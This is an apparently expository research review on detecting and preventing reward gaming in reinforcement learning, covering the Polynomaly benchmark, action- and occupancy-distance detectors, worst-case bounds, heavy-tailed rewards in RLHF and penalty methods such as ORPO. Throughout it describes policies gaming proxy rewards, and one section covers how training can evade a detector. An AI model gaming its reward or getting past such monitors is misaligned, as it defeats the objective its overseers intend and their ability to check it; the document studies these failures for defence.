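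But a detector can also be systematically wrong, like the mean in the invented example of the restless candidate. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) studied this in image recognition, where they had enough data to rule out luck as the main cause. They took collections of labelled images, treated each class in turn as the anomaly and the rest as normal, and fitted detectors to the normal images only.

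On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the AUROC fell below 50% in 43% of cases when the detectors compared raw pixels, and in half of cases when they compared a neural network's compressed version of the images. These figures are averages over three standard detectors, so no single bad detector accounts for them. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of simple pictures of clothing, the AUROC fell below 50% in only 3% of cases when the detectors compared pixels.

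The difference comes from how much the classes overlap. The normal images in CIFAR-10 span nine classes and vary widely. If the images of the tenth class fall near the middle of these, a detector that measures distance from normality rates them as more normal than many of the normal images. Ascárate and colleagues measure overlap as the share of each image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. Computed on pixels, this share is about 76% for CIFAR-10 and 24% for Fashion-MNIST.

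Ascárate and colleagues argue that reversing the score, so that *low* distances count as suspicious, doesn't help, because the right direction depends on which class is the anomaly, and nobody knows that in advance. They call this *score-direction instability*. The same problem appears on a small scale in Polynomaly. Reversing the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence would raise its AUROC on the epidemic task from 45.2% to 54.8% but lower it on the bottleneck task from 88.9% to 11.1%. A user with an unfamiliar proxy and no labels would have no way to choose between the two directions.

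The analogy with images is imperfect because Polynomaly's detectors measure distance from one trusted policy, while the image detectors measure distance from a large, varied set of normal examples. The same problem can still arise when acceptable policies differ from the trusted one in more ways, or more often, than gaming policies do. A policy that games its reward through a few actions will look closer to the trusted policy than an acceptable policy with a different driving style.

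A stronger detector wouldn't necessarily fix this. Someone with Polynomaly's labels could find a summary of the distances that scores above 50% on every task, perhaps by combining the mean and the range. But with only 74 policies to fit, that summary might just reflect the quirks of these five tasks.

### What happened to the benchmark afterwards

Pan and colleagues proposed the detection task in a 2021 workshop version of the paper, and they presented the full version at the ICLR conference in 2022 to encourage further research. A search in October 2026 found no later detector tested on Polynomaly, so the three baseline detectors' scores seem to be the only ones published. The search didn't find the conference's reviews of the paper either, so the referees' opinion of the benchmark is unknown.

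Laidlaw and colleagues later used the benchmark's traffic and epidemic simulations to test ways of *preventing* reward gaming during training, as did *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used them to test a method that corrects the proxy. In that method, people choose between rollouts of the proxy-trained policy and rollouts of a reference policy, and the algorithm learns a correction from their choices without having to classify any policy as gaming.

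Later research on detection used other data. The closest successor for reinforcement learning is the detector of Akter and colleagues, which reached a precision of 78.4%, a recall of 81.7% and an AUROC of about 81% on 2,156 labelled runs from 15 environments. These results are not directly comparable with Polynomaly's, most of which are lower, because the detector judges single runs instead of whole policies. More importantly, two of its six components compare the proxy reward with the true objective, information that Pan and colleagues withheld from their detectors.

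*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merged eleven public datasets on reward gaming into one benchmark, which doesn't include Polynomaly. Its detectors are language models that read a transcript and estimate the probability that it shows gaming, without comparing it with a trusted policy. The best detector had a pooled AUROC of 96.2% over 5,021 examples. The sampling error is small with that many examples, but the four strongest models with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which an AI system uses tools over many steps. Quan and colleagues warn that pooling can inflate a detector's score, because some of the score may come from telling an easy case of gaming in one dataset from an easy honest case in another. They therefore also report the average AUROC per dataset.

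## Does a small distance in actions guarantee a small loss of true reward?

A candidate that acts exactly like the trusted policy in every state it reaches earns the same true reward. Every useful candidate differs at least slightly from the trusted policy, so a detector also needs a small distance to imply a small loss. A standard bound limits the loss based on the distance, but in tasks with many steps it guarantees almost nothing.

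### The compounding bound

The bound uses *total variation*, another measure of the distance between two action distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

The total variation between two policies is the chance that they pick different actions when their random choices are matched up as well as possible. In the epidemic example, where the squared Hellinger distance was 0.138, the total variation is 0.5.

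Scale the true reward $R$ to lie between 0 and 1 at every step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number below 1. $J(\pi, R)$ is a weighted average of the rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation over the states the candidate reaches, with the same weights.

A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often, on average, it reaches each state and takes each action there. $J$ depends on the policy only through this measure, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies' values of $J$ can't differ by more than the total variation between their occupancy measures. That has two sources:

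1. The policies act differently in the same states. This contributes at most $\varepsilon$.
2. The policies reach different states. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) contains a proof that this contributes at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. One different action can change every later state, and the later steps have a combined weight of $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ relative to the current one.

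Adding the two gives

$$|J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{trusted}}, R)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ in their traffic and epidemic simulations, so the bound multiplies the distance by 100. If the policies choose different actions only 1% of the time, the bound is $0.01/0.01 = 1$. This guarantees nothing, because a loss of 1 is the whole range of the reward.

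### One decisive state

The bound is not loose, because a simple example reaches it exactly. Suppose a car must either merge or stop in the first step of a run, and can't undo the choice. Merging gives a true reward of 1 at every step, and stopping gives 0 at every step. The trusted policy always merges, the candidate always stops, and the two policies agree on every later action.

The total variation is 1 in the first state and 0 in all the others. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first step has a weight of 0.01, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but the candidate still loses all of the true reward.

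The worst case is milder if the disagreement can't concentrate like this. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the runs in which two policies have agreed so far from those in which they have already disagreed. Only runs with a disagreement can lose reward. If the total variation is at most 1% in *every* state, the same reasoning limits the loss to about 0.50, which is still half of the range. Checking every state is also much harder than checking an average. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) adds that a bound based on the worst state can be large because of states that the policy rarely visits.

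The loss depends mostly on how much damage one action can do. Let $c$ be the largest difference that a single choice of action can make to the total discounted true reward, if the trusted policy takes over afterwards. The loss is then at most $\varepsilon c$. In the merging example, $c$ is 100 because the choice decides every later reward. In a task where the trusted policy can quickly repair any mistake, $c$ might be 2, and a 1% disagreement would reduce the true reward by at most 0.02. So a small distance can be reassuring when mistakes can be repaired quickly, but the engineer has to know something about the true reward to tell whether they can.

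The problem remains without discounting. For tasks that continue indefinitely, *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a constant that depends on how the environment moves between states. For a run of $T$ steps with equal weights, the bound on the average loss per step is $T\varepsilon$. In the 200-day epidemic task, the average total variation would therefore have to be below 0.005 for the bound to guarantee anything.

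The Polynomaly detectors use other distances, but these can be related to total variation. Average total variation is at most $\sqrt{2h}$, where $h$ is the mean squared Hellinger distance, so $h$ would have to be below 0.0000125 for the bound on reward loss to help. The invented epidemic candidates that looked close to the trusted policy earlier had a mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.007, which is on roughly the same scale as $h$ for such similar distributions, so they were hundreds of times too far away.

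### Slightly too little insulin

Losses can also build up without any decisive moment. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example in which a policy observes the glucose levels of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and sets their insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The trusted policy imitates a standard controller that the simulator's original designers tuned.

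A policy trained on the proxy has an action distribution close to the trusted policy's, but is more likely to give slightly less insulin. No single dose looks alarming, but the shortfall accumulates until the patient's typical glucose level is far outside the healthy range.

As an invented example, suppose each reduced dose leaves blood glucose 2 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise be, and 98% of any excess carries over to the next step. The excess is 2 mg/dL after one step and 64 after fifty, and it approaches 100.

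A policy that gives slightly too little insulin at every step might never produce a large divergence, so the range could miss it as well as the mean. In the merging example, the range would be large if one of the comparisons fell on the decisive step.

A detector compares the two policies at the candidate's high glucose levels, which helps detection if the trusted policy responds strongly to them. The trusted policy would then recommend much more insulin than the candidate, widening the gap. But as in the epidemic task, the trusted network may have seen few such states in training.

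### Why no penalty on action distance is safe

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this in Theorem A.5 of their appendix. The theorem covers training on the proxy reward minus a penalty for distance from the trusted policy's actions. The distance can be any *f-divergence*, a family that includes the KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences and the squared Hellinger distance, and the penalty can grow with the distance in any way, however steeply. For every such penalty, and for any positive correlation $r$ below 1 between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised score but lowers the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues do prove a guarantee for distance between occupancy measures.

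The proof constructs an environment with four states. Two of them only produce the desired correlation, and the policy's actions in them don't matter. The other two are a good state, where the true reward is $+1$, and a bad state, where it is $-1$. The proxy reverses these signs. In the good state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it permanently to the bad state.

The trusted policy leaves the good state with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and the candidate leaves with probability $2(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these are 1% and 2%. The squared Hellinger distance between the policies is about 0.0009 in the good state and zero everywhere else, yet the candidate spends about a third less discounted time in the good state than the trusted policy does.

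With $\gamma = 0.999$, the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%. The distance is about 0.00009, but the candidate still spends a third less time in the good state. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the distance approaches 0, while the gain in proxy reward and the loss of true reward stay roughly constant. So for any fixed penalty weight, the penalty is smaller than the gain when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

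The same construction works against any fixed detection threshold above zero, whether the threshold applies to the mean distance or the range, because the distance is tiny in every state.

Still, the theorem is a worst-case result. Its environment is chosen after the penalty, so it doesn't rule out a penalty that works well in one particular environment. It also shows only that a bad policy with a good penalised score exists, not that training would find it. The loss in this construction is modest, at less than a sixth of the true reward's standard deviation under the trusted policy, so the merging example better shows how large the loss can be.

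### When the proxy has no ceiling

A task with only one step has no compounding. The discount factor is then effectively zero, so the bound is just $\varepsilon$. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the usual training of chatbots this way, with one prompt, one response and one reward. But the bound also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and many learned rewards have no such limits.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a proxy reward that another network has learned from people's judgements. Training usually subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines whether a small KL divergence limits the damage from the error.

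Whether a small distance guarantees a small loss depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the proxy reward under the original model is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

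We can construct one by choosing a high reward $t$ and making rewards above $t$ more common until their total probability is $c/t$, for some constant $c$. This raises the average reward by roughly $c$ or more. In the table, $c$ is 10, and the probability of a reward above $t$ in the original model is either $t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, or $e^{-t}$, which isn't.

| Reward threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
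|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain or more from increasingly rare and extreme responses while the divergence approaches zero. Extreme responses start out so unlikely under the exponential tail that making them more common always adds about 10 nats of divergence.

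The version of the theorem that covers policies requires a deterministic environment, a reward that depends only on the final state, and an original policy whose reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Text generation meets the first two conditions, since each new token extends the text and the reward depends on the finished text. The conclusion about true reward also requires that reward to be light-tailed, meaning not heavy-tailed. Under these conditions, as the KL divergence goes to zero, the average true reward approaches a value no higher than the original model's, however large the proxy reward becomes.

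This failure to improve isn't necessarily reward gaming in the sense of doing worse than the trusted policy. But the same construction works on losses. Kwa and colleagues mention that financial returns are heavy-tailed. If a trusted trading policy's losses are also heavy-tailed, then under the same conditions on the environment, other policies can have arbitrarily large average losses with a vanishing KL divergence from the trusted policy, by making rare disasters slightly more likely.

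Evidence from 2024 on whether this happens in practice is fairly reassuring for language models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. A policy that used the best example 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, a small gain for such a large divergence. They note that a bounded reward prevents the problem and that training might not find these policies. However, two small models are weak evidence about other reward models, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

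Limiting the *Rényi divergence* instead of the KL divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The Rényi divergence gives much more weight to outcomes that the candidate policy makes many times more likely than the trusted policy does. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table, the order-2 version is about 11.5, 16.1 and 20.7, rising as the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger distances shrink toward zero along with the KL divergence.

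### How low would a safe threshold have to be?

A low score therefore doesn't rule out a large loss of true reward. But the compounding bound implies that a large loss requires some minimum distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every candidate that loses 10% or more of the reward range must have an average total variation of at least 0.001. A detector with that threshold would flag all of them if it could measure the distance exactly.

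The threshold on the mean squared Hellinger distance would have to be 0.0000005. As an earlier example showed, two policies that favour the same acceleration but differ in their randomness can have a distance of 0.38. A detector this strict would probably flag every separately trained candidate, including the harmless ones.

Measuring the distance exactly is also unrealistic when bad behaviour is rare. If it appears in 1% of rollouts, there is a 95% chance that five rollouts won't include it, and a 72% chance that 32 won't. The detector might still pick up a slight change in the action probabilities at the point where the bad rollouts branch off, but it would miss everything after that. Estimating the Rényi divergence from ordinary rollouts is hard for the same reason, since the estimate depends on seeing the rare ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, you need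 about 300 rollouts if it occurs in 1 in 100, and about 30,000 if it occurs in 1 in 10,000.

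## Is it better to compare the states a policy reaches?

A detector that compares actions can miss a car parked on a ramp, because the trusted policy might also stay still in the same traffic. Comparing how much time each policy spends parked on the ramp would reveal the difference. Comparing states also gives a better guarantee, because with the right distance, staying close to the trusted policy limits the loss of true reward however long the task lasts. But this distance is much harder to measure.

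### Measuring where a policy spends its time

In symbols, a policy's occupancy measure gives each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ the weight

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

where the probability is the chance that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so an occupancy measure is a probability distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing two of them with the *chi-squared divergence*:

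$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)}.$$

In the earlier example of an irreversible choice between merging and stopping, the candidate always stops. Suppose the trusted policy now stops in 1% of its runs. Being stopped is then 100 times as common under the candidate, and the chi-squared divergence is 99. The average total variation between the two policies' actions is still about 0.01.

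If the trusted policy stops in one run out of 10,000, the chi-squared divergence rises to 9,999, while the KL divergence between the occupancy measures only rises from 4.6 to 9.2 nats. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio of the two weights and the KL divergence with its logarithm, so the chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to behaviour very rare under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy never stops, both are infinite.

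### A guarantee on the true reward

The guarantee depends on how good the proxy is in the situations that the trusted policy reaches. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over the trusted policy's occupancy measure. Let $g$ be the candidate's gain in average proxy reward over the trusted policy, and $G$ its gain in average true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. If $r$ is positive, Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees that

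$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The true gain is at least the proxy gain minus a penalty for distance, with the difference divided by the correlation. The penalty is smaller for a better proxy and zero for a perfect one.

The theorem's one condition is that the trusted policy at least occasionally reaches every state the candidate reaches and takes every action the candidate takes there. For states the trusted policy never reaches and actions it never takes, the correlation provides no information, and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

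To prove the theorem, we standardize both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy reward. This difference, the mismatch, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ under the trusted policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the trusted policy's distribution to the candidate's changes the mean of any quantity by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times its standard deviation under the trusted policy. The mean mismatch under the candidate is $g - rG$, so $g - rG$ can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

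The same inequality, applied to the proxy reward alone, implies that $g$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A candidate with a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations must therefore have a chi-squared divergence of at least 4.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a sharper bound under the same condition, by finding the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy:

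$$G \ge r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The table gives both bounds for a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2.

| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain, Theorem 5.1 | Guaranteed true gain, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | −1.25 | −1.15 |

At a divergence of 4, the candidate has changed its behaviour only in ways that raise the proxy reward, and the sharper bound gives its exact true gain. At a divergence of 25, neither bound can rule out gaming or confirm it, since by the same reasoning the true gain could be anything from −1.15 to 4.35.

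### From guarantee to alarm

Both bounds reach zero when the chi-squared divergence equals $g^2/(1-r^2)$, so they clear the same candidates. A detector could therefore clear any candidate that has a positive proxy gain and a divergence below that value, and flag the rest. If the theorem's condition holds and the detector is given the exact values of $r$ and the divergence, it will catch every gaming policy.

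The Polynomaly detectors score a candidate by distance alone. Here, a candidate with a larger proxy gain is allowed to be further from the trusted policy, provided enough of its change in behaviour goes into raising the proxy reward. The ratio of $g$ to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ must be above 0.60 when the correlation is 0.8, above 0.87 when it is 0.5 and above 0.95 when it is 0.3. A weak proxy therefore allows only small incidental differences of the kind any separately trained policy would have.

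The correlation is hard to estimate in practice because doing so requires the true reward for many individual states that the trusted policy reaches, not just an overall judgment that the policy is acceptable. The task is easier when the proxy is a model trained to predict the true reward. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the correlation is at least 0.8 if the model's mean squared error under the trusted policy is at most 20% of the true reward's variance.

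The detector can also raise false alarms. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards, but no policy that meets the theorem's condition has a bound above zero. The detector would raise an alarm for every improvement there.

Like the Hellinger distance, the chi-squared divergence can be large for two policies that drive almost identically but with little randomness, and it has no upper limit. Suppose two policies reach the same states but favour accelerations that differ by 0.1 metres per second squared. If the accelerations of both policies have a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is $e - 1$, or about 1.7. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the divergence is $e^4 - 1$, or about 54, well above the limit of 11.1 in the example.

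A detector can avoid part of this problem by ignoring actions and comparing only how often each policy reaches each state. The theorem still holds for this *state-only* occupancy measure if both rewards depend only on the state. The traffic task doesn't meet this condition because its rewards penalise acceleration.

### Estimating the distance from rollouts

A traffic simulation has far too many states for anyone to tabulate its occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a *discriminator*, a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' rollouts apart. It receives a state and an action, and training pushes its output up for pairs from the candidate and down for pairs from the trusted policy. With perfect training, the output is

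$$d(s,a) = \ln \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)}.$$

An output of 2, for example, means the pair is about 7.4 times as common under the candidate as under the trusted policy. The mean of $e^{d} - 1$ over the candidate's rollouts estimates the chi-squared divergence.

This procedure requires only a record of what the trusted policy did. The Polynomaly detectors relied on what the trusted policy would do in unfamiliar states, which was a weak point. Recordings of human drivers could even serve as the standard of comparison, without a network trained to imitate them.

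But comparing states takes far more data than comparing actions. The Polynomaly detectors compared actions at 135 points for each traffic policy, while Laidlaw and colleagues collected 40,000 steps in each of 250 rounds of training for their traffic task, though those steps also trained the policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives an error bound for the discriminator's ratios. One part of that bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

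The exponential also magnifies the discriminator's mistakes. If the output is too high by 1, the estimated ratio is about 2.7 times the true ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the discriminator's effect on each reward, and when they removed the cap, numerical errors stopped the training. They also discard the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate the divergence. This makes sense for stabilising training, but a detector that did the same could miss rare, drastic behaviour. If a candidate does something drastic in 0.5% of its steps, those steps probably have the highest ratios and would be discarded.

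Laidlaw and colleagues found that their discriminator's output matched the correct ratio well in the glucose task, where they could compare the two. However, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports that the original method updated the discriminator too few times per round, so the trained policies still reached states and actions that the trusted policy never did. Training the discriminator more thoroughly made this much rarer. The paper recorded no such visits in the epidemic and glucose tasks, but it does not rule out that the discriminator missed some rare ones.

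### Using the distance as a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by training policies to stay close to a trusted one. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The theorem suggests $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. The policy and the discriminator take turns training, so the discriminator keeps up as the policy changes.

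They compared occupancy penalties with action penalties in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations, in a chatbot task and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one serves as the true reward. The chatbot gives one response to each prompt, so action and occupancy distances are the same, and they could use this task only to compare the chi-squared divergence with the KL divergence.

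The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at whichever penalty strength worked best. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
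| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| State-only occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-only occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
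| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The difference is clearest in glucose control, where the harm comes from giving slightly too little insulin at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the action penalty with 21 combinations of divergence and strength, and the median true reward was below the trusted policy's in every one. The best state-action occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

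Laidlaw and colleagues use the same glucose simulator as Pan and colleagues but swap the proxy and the true reward. Pan and colleagues took the patient's health as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Their larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patients' risk, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. That counts as a failure in their version, though the same policies might count as an improvement in the version Laidlaw and colleagues use. A detector that measures only distance would give a policy the same score in both.

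The advantage of occupancy is smaller and less consistent in traffic. Both action penalties nearly halved the trusted policy's shortfall, while the state-only chi-squared penalty barely improved on the trusted policy. The state-only KL penalty had a median close to those of the action penalties, but its five runs varied so widely that at least one must have gamed the proxy badly. These weaker results may be partly because the traffic rewards depend on acceleration and a state-only distance ignores the action. State-action occupancy still performed best, but only modestly better than the action penalties.

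It is surprising that action penalties worked here at all, because the mean action distances did little better than guessing on Polynomaly's on-ramp task. The penalty may have worked because it applies from the start of training, when the car begins to hesitate, and so prevents the policy from ever learning to park. A detector is applied only after training, when the policy has already learned to park. The two experiments also used different trusted policies.

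In the epidemic task, action penalties made almost no difference to the true reward. Occupancy penalties helped, but the best one closed only about a fifth of the gap between the trusted policy and a policy trained on the true reward. State-only KL beat state-only chi-squared there, contrary to what the theory suggests. In the chatbot task, chi-squared had a slightly better median than KL and was more reliable. At the best KL penalty strength, one of the five runs produced a model whose responses beat the original model's in only 12% of comparisons, while none of the chi-squared runs fell below 51%.

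### Choosing the strength of the penalty

All these results use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified by measuring the true reward. A real user couldn't do that, and the choice of strength has a large effect. In the traffic task, an action penalty with a chi-squared strength of 0.0001 gave a true reward of −1,290, but a strength of 0.00004 gave −50,840, almost as bad as no penalty. The state-action occupancy penalty still worked at 0.00004, but some of its runs failed at half that strength.

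In glucose control, the state-action chi-squared penalty did worse than the trusted policy even at the strength given by the theorem, $\lambda = \sigma$. Its median true reward was −113,300, compared with −72,600 for the trusted policy. This strength is the most cautious version, suitable for any positive correlation, and if the method found the exact optimum, the result could never be worse than the trusted policy. The theorem isn't wrong, so the problem probably came from errors in the estimated distance or from training that failed to find the optimum. A detector that relied on the same estimates could make similar errors.

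### When a policy learns to get past the detector

ORPO uses the distance as a penalty, so its results are only indirect evidence about alarms. They are a harder test in one respect, because training searches for any way to raise the proxy reward without raising the measured distance, and can exploit flaws in the measure that never show up in a fixed collection of policies. Pan and colleagues suggested adding a detector to the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but noted that it would have to be adversarially robust, meaning that it keeps working while the policy is optimised to evade it. In the glucose task, action distances failed this test at every penalty strength, while state-action occupancy distances passed at some.

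Similar pressure can arise even if the detector only checks finished policies. If it flags a policy, the developers will probably change something and train again. If each gaming policy has a 10% chance of escaping detection, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten escapes is 65%.

The experiments provide much less evidence about false alarms. A successful penalty shows that a good policy exists near the trusted one, but good policies may also exist far away, and a detector would flag them. Scoring Polynomaly's 74 policies by occupancy distance would test this directly. The simulators can supply as many rollouts as the discriminator needs, and the existing scores for action distances would provide a baseline.

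*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* tries to make the penalty more robust. It trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. The resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's and comparable true rewards. The worst-case improvement is less impressive because the method directly maximises worst-case reward. The evaluation also excluded rollouts that contained states or actions never seen under the trusted policy, and those rollouts may be the most dangerous.

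The robust method still needs a value for the correlation. The paper selects the value that gives the best worst-case reward. The selected values range from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose control. This avoids using the true reward, but the selected value may not match the actual correlation between the two rewards. If a developer assumes 0.9 when the real correlation is 0.5, a candidate with a proxy gain of 2 and a chi-squared divergence of 10 would pass the test with a supposedly guaranteed true gain of about 0.7 standard deviations, even though it could have lost 1.1.

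## Where does the trusted policy come from, and what if it is a poor one?

Comparing actions and comparing states both require a trusted policy. Researchers have obtained one in several ways, and a poor choice can make either comparison misleading.

### Sources of trusted policies

For each Polynomaly task, Pan and colleagues chose a small-to-medium network as the trusted policy, because they had found that smaller networks earned a reasonable true reward without gaming. The sizes vary a lot, with one hidden layer of four units for the on-ramp task and two layers of 96 for the misweighted merge task. The mean distances worked best on the two tasks with the largest trusted networks. Very crude networks may be poor standards of comparison, but this can't be established from five tasks that differ in many other ways.

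Laidlaw and colleagues instead started from existing behaviour, such as a standard model of human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same simulators and describes training its trusted networks to copy recorded behaviour. The traffic network copied a handful of runs by the human-driving model, the glucose network copied a handful of runs by an insulin controller, and the epidemic network copied strategies that governments used against COVID-19. None of these networks were trained on the proxy reward, so training did not encourage them to exploit its flaws, but the handful of runs used for traffic and for glucose covers few situations.

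Another option is to train the trusted policy where the exploit earns no reward. The same paper comes close to this in its tomato-watering grid world, where standing in a sprinkler makes the tomatoes look watered and raises the proxy reward. Its trusted policy learned in a layout with only a few tomatoes, from the true reward, which gave no reward for standing in the sprinkler. In the full layout, that policy waters only three tomatoes. Designers can remove an exploit only if they know about it, and if they do, they could test candidate policies for it directly. The trusted policy might still help them catch other exploits, but nothing in its training prevents it from using those exploits itself.

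### Certifying a policy takes the reward that is missing

Calling a policy acceptable requires some knowledge of its true reward, and the detector is supposed to work without that knowledge. Even Pan and colleagues, who preferred small networks, relied on measuring the true reward, because only a chart of true reward against network size shows where gaming begins. A user without such a chart can't tell whether four units or 96 is small enough.

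The method can still work despite this circularity, because checking one policy once takes far fewer runs than checking every candidate. Reliably catching misbehaviour that occurs in 1% of runs takes about 300 runs per policy, so checking all 74 of Polynomaly's candidates would take about 22,200. With fewer runs per policy, a check can rule out only higher failure rates. At 95% confidence, five clean runs rule out rates above 45%, and 32 clean runs rule out rates above 9%.

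A one-off check has to measure the true reward, because an inspector who looked only at average speed would approve a car that parks on the ramp. The check covers only the policy tested, under the test conditions, so the developer has to repeat it after retraining the policy or when traffic patterns change. Long experience can partly replace a formal check, as with human driving, but only for harms that people would have noticed.

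### How a poor trusted policy misleads the detector

The worse the trusted policy is, the further the best policies are from it, which makes real improvements look suspicious. The inequality behind the occupancy guarantee also applies to the true reward, so a policy whose true reward is $G$ standard deviations higher than the trusted policy's must have a chi-squared divergence of at least $G^2$ from it. If the best policy is one standard deviation better, its divergence could be as low as 1, but if it is five standard deviations better, its divergence must be at least 25.

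Laidlaw and colleagues note that their guarantee can't certify any improvement in the extreme case where the only way to improve is to do something the trusted policy never does. In the grid world, a policy that waters a fourth tomato and one that stands in the sprinkler may both differ greatly from a policy that waters three. They also prove that if the trusted policy is nearly optimal, any policy with a guaranteed gain is nearly optimal too, although such a trusted policy leaves little room for improvement.

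A weak trusted policy also lowers the standard. If gaming means earning less true reward than the trusted policy, a candidate can exploit the proxy severely and not count as gaming, as long as the trusted policy earns even less true reward.

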